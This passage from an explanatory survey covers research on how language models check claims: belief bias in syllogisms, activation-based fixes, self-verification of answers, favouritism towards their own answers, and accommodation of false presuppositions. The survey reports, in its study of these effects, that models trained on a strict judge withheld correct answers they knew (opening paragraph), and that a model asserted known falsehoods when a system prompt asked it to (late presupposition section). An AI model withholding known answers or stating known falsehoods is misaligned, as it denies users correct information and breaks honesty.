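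When developers use a judge's verdicts as training rewards, the trained model can learn to withhold correct answers that the judge rejects. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". They set one judge, which had no reference answers, to be so strict that it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic despite assigning it a 96% probability of being correct. It rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training, Llama 3.1 8B refused to name 98% of such capitals that it had known before, although it could still name most of them when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". The same judge did not have this effect at its ordinary threshold. A judge that kept overriding correct references on one subject could presumably have a similar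 effect.

### Valid arguments with false conclusions

In logic, nobody disputes that a checker should set its own beliefs aside. An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are, so a valid argument can have a false premise and a false conclusion. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these examples of syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion:

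| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

To see that the whale argument is valid, a reader only has to suppose that all mammals walk, as a mathematician supposes that $\sqrt{2}$ is a fraction. People still tend to accept the rose argument and reject the whale one. Psychologists call this belief bias, and researchers who study it in language models often call it a content effect.

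Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured it in ten models, using 1,280 syllogisms about familiar categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. Their score compares a model's accuracy $A$ on believable and unbelievable conclusions, separately for valid and invalid arguments:

$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(A_{\text{valid, believable}} - A_{\text{valid, unbelievable}}\big) + \big(A_{\text{invalid, unbelievable}} - A_{\text{invalid, believable}}\big)\Big]$$

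A score of 0 means that believability makes no difference on average, and a score of 1 means that it decides every verdict. Qwen2.5-32B had these accuracies:

| Argument | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.6% |

For immediate answers, the two differences are 39.1 and 30.5 points, which average to a content effect of 0.348. Reasoning lowered the effect to 0.096, and for Qwen3-14B from 0.213 to 0.014. The model already had enough logical ability to get most of these arguments right, but it needed to work through them.

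Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and measured how much each model's accuracy dropped when logic and believability conflicted, compared with when the two agreed. The average drop was 10.8 points, but it was only 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the other extreme, it was 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

The average is a poor guide to belief bias, though. The researchers counted syllogisms about invented things, such as "blargs" and "zimons", as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 items on which logic and believability supposedly agree are invalid, and 58 of the 78 on which they conflict are valid. A model that called every argument invalid would therefore score about 52 points higher on the first group than on the second. Llama 3.2 3B nearly did that, recognising only 16.2% of the valid arguments. Gemma 3 27B accepted too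 many arguments of every kind and scored lower on the first group. The content-effect formula avoids this problem because it compares valid arguments only with valid ones, and invalid with invalid. The results for the best models are still reliable because those models made hardly any mistakes.

A larger Japanese test, *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025), supports the same finding. It used 5,000 valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions. GPT-5-mini accepted 99.7% of them and GPT-4o 79.5%. GPT-5-nano accepted 98.8% at its medium reasoning setting but only 69.2% at the minimum. The test measures how often disbelief leads a model to reject a valid argument, but it can't measure whether a model is good at logic, because a model that accepted every syllogism would get a perfect score.

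The researchers also retested GPT-4o on 100 syllogisms it had got wrong. With the original prompt, it answered 5% correctly. This rose to 76% when they warned it that the conclusions might conflict with common beliefs and told it to consider only the logic, and to 87% when they asked for step-by-step reasoning.

This partly resembles Gilbert's experiments, because models make more mistakes when they have less opportunity to reason. But Gilbert's interrupted students leaned towards "true", whereas these models leaned towards rejecting unbelievable claims. That fits the later experiments in which people doubted implausible claims from the start.

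One way to remove the bias is to keep the model's beliefs out of the logical step. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a 2026 competition on belief bias, which lowered a system's accuracy score in proportion to a logarithmic measure of its content effect. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on the main English-language task. Their system reduces each syllogism to its form, partly by using a language model, and looks the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. The lookup doesn't depend on beliefs about whales or roses, just as Lean's kernel doesn't depend on beliefs about prime numbers, but its result is reliable only if the syllogism was translated accurately.

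### How "valid" and "true" overlap inside a model

Bertolazzi and colleagues then searched the models' activations for the source of the bias. They asked each model to classify arguments as valid or invalid and, separately, statements as true or false. For each task, they found a direction in the activations using the same method as for a simple truth probe, except that they grouped the examples by the model's own answers.

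They compared the resulting directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the similarity between "valid" and "true" was roughly 0.5 to 0.64. The similarity between "valid" and two unrelated distinctions, whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another, was between −0.17 and 0.13, so "valid" and "true" don't overlap just because both tasks have two possible answers.

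Changing the activations showed that the overlap affects verdicts. Adding or subtracting the "true" direction while a model judged an argument could flip its verdict on validity, and the "valid" direction could flip verdicts on truth. In nearly all the models, this worked on more than three quarters of the examples in at least one layer. The researchers measured activations just before the answer, so the directions may partly represent the approving word the model is about to produce. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the directions have low similarity with the "harmless" direction.

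Across models and prompts, the content effect was larger when the overlap was greater. But step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect without reducing the overlap, so it apparently lets a model reach the right verdict despite the overlap, perhaps because the written steps give it something other than plausibility to judge by.

To separate the two judgments, the researchers subtracted the average activation during truth judgments from the average during validity judgments, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations as it judged arguments. At the best layer, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B, with no loss of accuracy. They suggest, plausibly but without having tested it, that the overlap comes from training data, because most valid arguments people write down also have true premises. A model may therefore have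 seen too few arguments like the whale one to learn to tell validity from truth.

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) tried a different correction in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They trained small networks to convert a model's activations for an argument about, for example, flowers and water into the activations it would have for "All X need Y". They then blended the converted activations into the model as it read the argument. Their score multiplied accuracy by one minus the belief bias, so a model couldn't do well by relying on plausibility. The average score over six models rose from 58.1 to 97.0 in English. The same networks, trained only on English, raised the average from 47.8 to 85.6 in languages such as French and Chinese.

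These gains don't necessarily mean the models were reasoning abstractly. The training moved the representations of valid arguments closer to those of abstract valid ones and further from those of invalid ones, so the small networks may have learned to detect validity and pass the answer to the model. Even then, they relied on information in the model's own activations, so a biased model evidently has information about an argument's validity that it doesn't fully use in its verdict.

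### Evidence against a model's own conclusion

A model can also resist a premise because of a conclusion it has just reached. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) studies this with conversations built from general rules and invented words, so that models can't rely on what they learned in training. In one example, tools are generally made of titanium, and the Zibber is a tool. A model should conclude that the Zibber is made of titanium, then withdraw that conclusion when it learns that the Zibber is an exception.

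After each new fact, the researchers asked the model whether the conclusion held, and then whether the fact had strengthened it, weakened it or left it unchanged. For cases in which a model had just said yes, they subtracted its accuracy after evidence against the conclusion from its accuracy after evidence for it. They interpret a positive gap as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports what one already thinks and resist evidence that doesn't.

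On problems of this kind, GPT-5.1 correctly revised its answer in only 3.5% of the cases where it should have, and its gap was 0.94. Qwen3-32B's gap was 0.67 without reasoning and 0.01 with it. But GPT-5-mini, which also reasons, had a gap of 0.67. It classified the new fact as weakening 95.4% of the time but correctly changed its answer only 20.3% of the time.

These figures probably exaggerate the bias. The right answer is still yes after supporting evidence, so a model that simply repeated its last answer would have the largest possible gap without favouring any conclusion. In everyday English, evidence can also weaken a conclusion without overturning it, so GPT-5-mini's two answers need not contradict each other. Under the rules of the test, though, it should have dropped the conclusion. GPT-5-mini had almost no gap on simpler problems, in which a property passes down a hierarchy of categories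 unless something blocks it.

The order of the questions also mattered. When the researchers asked about the effect of the new fact first, Gemma 4 31B recognised weakening evidence in 26% of cases instead of 97%. Deciding first whether the conclusion still held seems to have helped it work out what the evidence meant. A mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, which had shown no bias in the original order, had a gap of 0.26 in the new one.

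Models that judge real claims can also notice evidence without using it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines cases in which a judge ruled for one side although the evidence was mixed and the judge was allowed to say so. When asked to list the evidence along with the verdict, most judges usually included items that went against their own ruling. Two open-weight judges did this less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. When a judge listed counterevidence, it had not missed that evidence, so showing the judge more of it might not have helped.

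Bias can also enter earlier, when a model decides what evidence to look for. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a classic experiment in which a player tries to discover a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing sequences and hearing whether they fit. Suppose 2, 4, 6 fits, and the player guesses the rule is "even numbers going up by two". Trying 8, 10, 12 will get a yes even if the real rule is "any increasing numbers". The player could expose the mistake by trying 1, 2, 3, because a yes would contradict the guess.

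The researchers tested eleven models, which often proposed sequences that fitted their own guess about the rule. When instructions adapted from work on people encouraged the models to try to prove themselves wrong, the average rate of discovering the rule rose from 42% to 56%. The researchers then trained models to do this without the instructions, and the improvement carried over to a different puzzle and to correcting mistakes in mathematics.

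## Whether a model can find errors in an answer it has given

When a user asks a chatbot "Are you sure?", the chatbot has to check a claim it has just endorsed. It isn't obvious how a model could do this. If it chose the answer it found most likely, rating the options again by the same measure will produce the same answer.

Research on human decisions offers two accounts of confidence. In the first-order account, one signal both selects the answer and determines how confident the person is in it. The second-order account adds a partly separate signal that evaluates the finished answer and can conflict with it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares this distinction to the one between recall and recognition. Someone who can't recall an actor's name may offer a wrong one and then recognise at once that it is wrong.

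A first-order system, which judges its answer using only the probabilities that determined the answer, can sometimes report that it is probably wrong. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.40 as the capital of Australia, "Canberra" 0.35 and "Melbourne" 0.25. It will answer "Sydney", but it could also report a 0.60 probability that this answer is wrong. It couldn't prefer "Canberra" on the same numbers. If there are only two options, the chosen one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a first-order system could never report that its answer was probably wrong.

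### Gemma's verdicts on its own answers

Kumaran and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, put 7,227 trivia questions to the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, in three steps:

1. The model gave a short answer and chose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. In a new prompt, it saw the question and its answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. (This is close to the P(True) method, with a verdict in place of a probability.)
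3. It gave a second answer, which could be the same as the first.

The model confirmed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it rejected about 8 wrong ones and 1 or 2 right ones, and accepted about 17 wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second. The model picked the most probable token at every step, so lucky resampling can't explain the improvement.

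A first-order account doesn't fit these verdicts well. Among the wrong answers, the probability the model had given to the words of its answer barely predicted which ones it would reject, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's stated confidence predicted this better, at 0.70.

The researchers found a much better predictor of the model's verdicts in its activations. In the second prompt, a line break separates the answer from the instruction to verify it. Information flows only forwards, so the activation at the line break can reflect the question and the answer but not the instruction. A linear probe there predicted the verdicts on wrong answers with a score of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for stated confidence and answer probability combined. The verdict was therefore largely determined before the model processed the instruction. But the probe predicts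 the model's verdict on an answer, not whether the answer is wrong.

The line break also carries some information about which errors the model can fix. When Gemma rejected a wrong answer, it nearly always gave another, and about a third of these replacements were right. The probe slightly predicted which replacements would be right (0.614), while the model's stated confidence and other outputs did not (0.475). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the signal encodes whether the model has the knowledge to correct itself. That seems too strong for a score of 0.614, although the score for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B was somewhat higher, at 0.679.

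### Whether the model uses the signal

The researchers changed the signal to find out whether it affects the verdict. They used $d'$, a standard measure of sensitivity, to measure how well the verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones. A $d'$ of 0 means no separation. In some tests, they replaced the starting values of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, then restored the original activation at a single position. In others, they left the answer intact and replaced the activation at single positions with an average.

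| Change to the model's processing | $d'$ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.17 |
| Answer blurred | 0.09 |
| Answer blurred, line break restored at layer 30 | 0.89 |
| Answer blurred, last answer token restored at layer 15 | 1.23 |
| Last answer token averaged out at layer 27 | 0.82 |
| Last answer token and line break averaged out at layer 27 | 0.31 |

Restoring the line break recovered (0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09), or about 74%, of what blurring had removed. Averaging out the line break made almost no difference at any layer when the last answer token was intact, but it did further damage when that token was missing too. The signal at the line break is therefore sufficient for most of the error detection but not necessary, because the last answer token carries much the same information.

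A probe could also read the verdict at two later positions, but restoring the activations there had no effect. This illustrates why Herrmann and Levinstein require that a model use a state before anyone calls it a belief. The line break's contribution is still somewhat uncertain. Its activation may carry a trace of the answer as well as an evaluation of it. If so, restoring it would give later layers a trace of the answer to evaluate rather than a completed evaluation.

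### The effect of seeing one's own answer

Gemma missed most of its errors, perhaps because it could see that it had given those answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of seeing an earlier answer, mainly with Gemma 3 12B. The model first answered questions with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. A second prompt asked for a final answer and either displayed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice from a fictitious second model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

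| Experiment | Changed its answer when shown | Changed its answer when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Invented cities, with latitudes listed in the prompt | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| First answer credited to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

The effect remained in the experiment with invented cities, where all the facts were in the prompt. This rules out the explanation that text in the prompt outweighs what the model remembers from training. The effect vanished when the prompt credited the first answer to another model, so the model wasn't just anchoring on any answer it saw.

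The model also was not simply copying the answer it was shown. In another test, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes displayed the wrong number as its earlier answer. It changed these wrong answers 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, which were right.

A model that changes its answer less often may be keeping right answers, so a lower rate of change doesn't necessarily mean it is worse at finding errors. The researchers also sampled answers with some randomness, so many of the changes made when the first answer was hidden were probably noise. The model's confidence is stronger evidence of bias. Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this added no information about latitudes.

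The same model also gave up its answers too readily when the advice disagreed. Suppose it is 80% confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63$$

When its first answer was hidden, the model's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 0.37, and the model would switch answers. Supporting advice had close to the right effect. So the model favoured its own answer but did not discount evidence against it, unlike the models that Sadhu and colleagues found resisting new facts.

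### Accepting one's own errors more than other models' errors

A model's own errors are hard to compare with errors it didn't make. In the 2026 study, Kumaran and colleagues also planted wrong answers written by GPT-4o for 1,929 of the trivia questions. Gemma accepted 59% of its own errors, 31% of the plausible planted ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of those from an unrelated subject.

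Gemma's own errors were all on questions it had got wrong, whereas most of the planted errors were on questions it could answer. Suppose it could answer three quarters of them. If it accepted 60% of planted errors on the rest, and 21% on the questions it could answer, it would accept

$$0.25 \times 0.60 + 0.75 \times 0.21 \approx 0.31$$

That matches the observed 31% without any favouritism towards its own answers.

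Some models' errors are also harder for any checker to spot. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), three models from that year wrote and checked proofs for olympiad problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's proofs than in the other models' proofs, so Gemini's poor result on its own work may not reflect leniency towards itself.

A study of medical images handles both problems better. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six fairly small open-weight models answer questions about the images. Each model then judged every wrong answer from all six, without being told who had written it, which produced 122,364 judgments. If $p$ is the probability that a checker accepts a wrong answer, their statistical model is roughly

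$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{checker} + \text{author} + \text{dataset} + \beta \cdot \text{own} + \text{question effects}$$

"Own" is 1 if the checker wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. The checker term accounts for models that accept almost any answer, and the author term accounts for models whose errors are unusually convincing. The question effects account for differences between questions, differences between individual answers, and cases where a checker finds a particular question hard.

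The result for each checker is an odds ratio, $e^{\beta}$. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 50% chance has odds of 1. The six odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, and all were statistically significant. A checker that would accept another model's error half the time would accept a comparable error of its own about 70% of the time at an odds ratio of 2.32, and about 90% of the time at 8.53.

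These checkers weren't knowingly defending their own work, although they might have recognised their own style. A simpler explanation is that the misreading that produced an answer also makes it look right when the same model checks it. The odds ratio doesn't control for this.

Jin and colleagues also tested a balanced set of right and wrong answers. The models favoured their own answers in both cases, by about 7 percentage points more when the answers were wrong. Much of that average came from one model, Gemma 4, which had a difference of 26 points. The difference was not significant for any single model after correction for multiple tests. A general tendency of models to agree with themselves could therefore explain a good part of the result.

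### Commitment or shared ignorance

A model may miss its own error because it favours an answer it has given. It may also lack the relevant fact, or have a false belief that produces the same answer every time, as models with planted beliefs do. Hiding the answer should remove the favouritism, but not the ignorance or the false beliefs.

On the medical questions, hiding the models' wrong answers did little to help them find the right ones. Jin and colleagues took 1,503 wrong answers and had the models solve the same questions again without seeing those answers. Only 8.3% of the new answers were right, and 75.7% repeated the original error or were compatible with it.

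Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, found something similar for eight models on problems in mathematics, science and common sense. They compared two methods of checking. In the first, the model reviewed its full response. In the second, it wrote questions about the facts and calculations behind the response, answered them without seeing the response, and then compared the results. The second method caught only slightly more of the wrong responses (59%, compared with 55%) and left the same share of right responses alone.

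The models missed 45 of every 100 wrong responses with the response in view and 41 with the more independent check. Seeing the answer apparently explains few of the misses. However, the model still saw its response when it gave the final verdict, so some favouritism could have returned then.

Giving a model relevant information helps it find errors, but hiding the answer doesn't. In a small experiment, Jin and colleagues asked models to check whether a marked region was in, for instance, the left or right half of an image. With no help, the models were right in 48% of attempts. Telling them the region's horizontal position, which settles the question, raised this to 57%, but telling them its vertical position didn't help (44%).

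But ignorance can't be the whole explanation. When Samanta and colleagues told models that their reasoning was wrong, and had them find the first faulty step and continue from there, self-correction produced gains of 15% to 31%. Some of the gain came from allowing several attempts, with an outside checker stopping the model once its answer was right. Still, models could often produce a right answer after failing to notice that their first one was wrong.

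The evidence suggests that ignorance and false beliefs cause most missed errors on questions that depend on facts or on reading an image. Commitment to an answer clearly affects how readily a model changes it, but the 2025 experiments by Kumaran and colleagues don't establish how many errors this commitment causes the model to miss.

### Better checks by the same model

If a model often accepts its own errors, asking it to check repeatedly can make its answers worse. In the medical study, models' average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% over five rounds of answering, checking and revising. Samanta and colleagues had better results with a procedure that goes back to the first faulty step. When models did their own checking, the procedure corrected 10.8% of initially wrong responses and made 3.9% of initially right ones wrong. But the longer the process ran, the worse the models became at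 recognising the right answers that remained.

Jin and colleagues designed a sharper check called MirageCheck, which works on answers that the model has already accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer.
2. It compares the two answers and writes a neutral question about what in the image would distinguish them.
3. In a fresh context, it answers that question from the image alone, without seeing either answer.
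4. It decides which of the two answers the observation supports, without knowing which came first. The original answer stands only if the observation supports it.

The second answer only determines what to look for, so it doesn't count as a vote against the first. Averaged over the five sets of questions, the share of wrong answers that models accepted fell from about 73% to 40%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on right and wrong answers, rose from 55.5% to 61.2%. Acceptance of right answers must therefore have fallen too, from about 84% to 62%, so part of the improvement came from models being stricter about all answers. In the five-round procedure, MirageCheck kept average accuracy at 41.3%, which prevented the decline but produced almost no gain.

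Training can also make models better at checking their own answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had small models solve mathematics problems and compared their answers with the correct ones. They then had the models judge equal numbers of their own right and wrong solutions, and rewarded accurate judgments. The table shows how accurately the models judged solutions before and after this training, and after ordinary training in solving problems.

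| Model | Before | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the models to solve problems improved the two smaller models' checking little or not at all, but it helped the largest model almost as much as training it to check did. These tests used another model's solutions, so they measure checking in general. The researchers also report that the smallest model became much better at judging its own solutions.

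Models trained only to check answers became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to check averaged 38.4% on six sets of problems, compared with 38.9% for the one trained to solve, and used about a quarter as many tokens. A model that is better at recognising errors may do less unnecessary rechecking.

### Checking by a different model

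Another model won't favour an answer because it gave it, and may not share the false belief behind it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-checking with checking by other models, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. They imagined a solver that keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, and defined the checker's gain as

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are right} - \text{solver's own accuracy}$$

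Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a checker accepts 54 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Of the 70 accepted answers, 77% are right, a gain of 17 percentage points over the solver's 60%. If the checker accepted 28 of the wrong answers instead, the gain would fall to 6 points.

Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and generally largest when the checker came from a different family of models. This advantage may have arisen partly because strong checkers often judged weaker solvers, whose accuracy had more room to improve. But even among pairs from different families, checkers accepted more of the solver's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike.

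Reasoning training made the Qwen models less useful for checking their own answers but more useful for checking those of other model families. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check themselves while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Any error left in the final answer has therefore probably already survived a check by the same model.

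Checking also helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than with questions that depend on knowledge, just as the proposed factors of 8,051 were easier to check than the finance answers.

Olympiad proofs are a harder test, because one unjustified step can invalidate a long proof. Pandit and colleagues had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in 200 proofs, then tested 29 checkers. GPT-5 had the highest balanced accuracy at 86.5%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 83.4% and GPT-5-Mini at 81.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.6%. The weakest checkers approved almost every step. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at mathematics.

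Pandit and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped the checkers they tried it on, but taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from one small model did not help. Repeated verdicts from the same model may repeat its mistakes. When GPT-5, Gemini and Claude checked their own proofs, the share of steps they judged correctly was, on most problems, larger than the share they had written correctly. This was an easy standard for Claude to meet, since it approved most steps and had written just over half of its own correctly.

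## Whether a model questions claims that a prompt takes for granted

In most of those experiments, researchers told the models to check an answer. Users rarely do that, but their questions often contain claims they take for granted, which linguists call presuppositions. For example, someone who asks "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" presupposes that London is the capital of France. A reply of "about nine million" is right about London's population, but it doesn't correct the false presupposition, which almost any model would reject if asked about it directly.

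Linguists say that listeners accommodate a presupposition when they quietly adopt it to keep a conversation going. A model that replies with only the number may have accepted the claim about France or ignored it. The user can't tell which, and may conclude that the model agrees.

### One falsehood in five framings

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested how much the framing of a falsehood matters. They wrote a false version of each of 25 facts and presented it to Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, in five ways.

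| How the falsehood came into the prompt | Wrong answers out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Presupposed in a question about something else | 18 |
| Backed by an appeal to general agreement | 4 |
| Backed by an invented source | 3 |
| Stated as a premise | 3 |
| Suggested by a leading question | 1 |

The model therefore corrected most of these falsehoods when the prompt stated them openly and asked for the truth. It also correctly answered all 20 control questions, which had true premises, so missing knowledge alone doesn't explain its errors. The comparison is flawed because the presupposing prompts asked about something else, such as London's population, while the others asked about the fact itself. The framing and the topic therefore changed together. The scoring also relied partly on whether the right name appeared in the answer, so some of the 18 errors may be replies that ignored the falsehood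 without repeating it.

Davide and Collovà also examined the model with a Jacobian lens, the tool that translates activations into words. In 25 of the 29 wrong answers, the right name was among the lens's ten top-ranked words. This alone is weak evidence that the model had noticed the error, because it would associate "Paris" with "capital of France" in any sentence. The researchers also removed the direction for the false name from the model's activations. This corrected 11 of the 25 answers, though it made three worse, while removing a random direction corrected none. The model evidently had the knowledge it needed to correct the error, whether or not it had compared that knowledge with the question.

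### Loaded questions about politics

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, ran a larger test in German, using the positions that four German parties had taken on 38 issues before the 2024 European elections. They asked directly whether a party held a certain position, and they also asked loaded questions that presupposed the wrong answer. In one loaded question, they asked whether voters resented the AfD's opposition to permanent border controls inside the EU, although the AfD, a far-right party, favours them. Llama 3 8B replied that there were signs many voters had been angry about the party's opposition.

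| Model | Direct questions answered correctly | Went along with the falsehood | Rejected it | Unclear reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 41.4% | 38.1% | 20.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.6% | 64.1% | 10.4% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.4% | 31.3% | 20.7% | 48.1% |

Ignorance explains some of this, since Llama did little better than guessing on the direct questions. But the researchers asked each direct question several times, which let them identify the facts a model reliably knew. Even when GPT-4o reliably knew the relevant fact, it rejected the falsehood in all three attempts for only 53% of the loaded questions.

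Lachenmaier and colleagues suspect that models imitate human politeness, since people avoid contradicting each other because it embarrasses whoever was wrong. In line with this, GPT-4o answered 89.5% of direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes and 63.6% when it was no. A habit of saying yes would produce the same difference, so the politeness explanation remains a guess.

### Reasoning models and newer models

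Reasoning can help a model notice a false presupposition before it answers. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether it does, using about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. Each claim appeared in five prompts, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for a supporting article with citations. Turning reasoning on made the models 2% to 11% more accurate overall, but they still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, disagreeing with 73.7% of the false claims.

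With the most forceful prompts, the failure rate was 37% to 70%. Those figures are hard to interpret because a model can write a one-sided article on request without accepting its thesis, as debaters do. The written reasoning is more informative. The researchers read 240 replies in which two open-weight models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning, and in 43%, it had left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In many of these replies, then, the model had started to question the claim but didn't continue.

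Newer models do better on some tests. Anthropic included questions with false premises in its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the results, the model rejected the premise 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. (The chart's axis was labelled "Dishonesty rate", which *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest* plausibly takes to be a slip.)

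BullshitBench, a public test, uses questions with nonsensical premises. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before late 2025 every model accepted such premises at least half the time, and that Claude models then began to object more than 70% of the time. Not every model has improved this much. In May 2026, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* recorded that the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly objected to 34 of 100 questions and partly challenged another 39. The test grades only what a model writes, so it can miss what the model noticed. *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"* found that in about 6% of the replies graded as accepting nonsense, the model had recognised the made-up premise and helped anyway.

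A model can also go along with a falsehood that it has already identified, and better checking wouldn't fix that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt asked it to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often than they did, provided it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

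### The cost of checking everything

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tried several methods that make a model list the presuppositions of every question and check each one. The methods that caught more false presuppositions also rejected more true ones. With no documents to consult, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93 of 100 false presuppositions in questions about cancer, but it also rejected 78 of 116 true ones. It did better on simpler facts when it could search the web, accepting 76% of the true presuppositions and rejecting 94% of the false ones.

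How much this matters depends on how common false presuppositions are. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions that people had really put to chatbots and found one or more false presuppositions in about 13. They therefore scored each method as

$$V = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T$$

where $V_F$ is its average score, from 1 to 5, on questions with a false presupposition, and $V_T$ its score on the rest. Suppose that a model answering directly scores 2 on the first kind and 5 on the second, while a model that checks everything scores 4.5 and 4. The direct model comes out ahead, at 4.61 to about 4.07. The real results followed this pattern, and simply answering the question was the best method overall.

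The formula counts a needless correction as equally bad as an accepted falsehood. That weighting is doubtful in medicine, where false presuppositions are probably also more common. Still, the experiment limits what one can conclude from Minerva's errors. Prompting a model to check more often helps only if it can also recognise true claims, and on the cancer questions even Gemini mostly couldn't.

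### Checking a claim when asked about a belief

Models also check claims when the question is about something else. When a user told GPT-4o that they thought knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, and then asked whether they, the user, believed this, it replied that this couldn't be determined. The correct answer was yes, because the user had just stated the belief, whether or not it is medically true.

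The example comes from Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, who built a test called KaBLE to study how models handle belief, knowledge and fact. They collected 500 true sentences from ten subjects, such as "QR codes were invented in Japan in 1994", and altered each one slightly to make it false. They then put all 1,000 sentences into 13 kinds of question, which gave 13,000 questions. Some ask whether the sentence is true. Others ask only what someone believes, with the options "yes", "no" and "undeterminable":

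- "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?"
- "James believes that *p*. Does James believe that *p*?"

The right answer to both of these is always yes. The 15 models in the first version of the study answered yes for 54.4% of false beliefs in the first person and 80.7% in the third.

The published version, from November 2025, covers 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises how much less often they acknowledged false beliefs than true ones:

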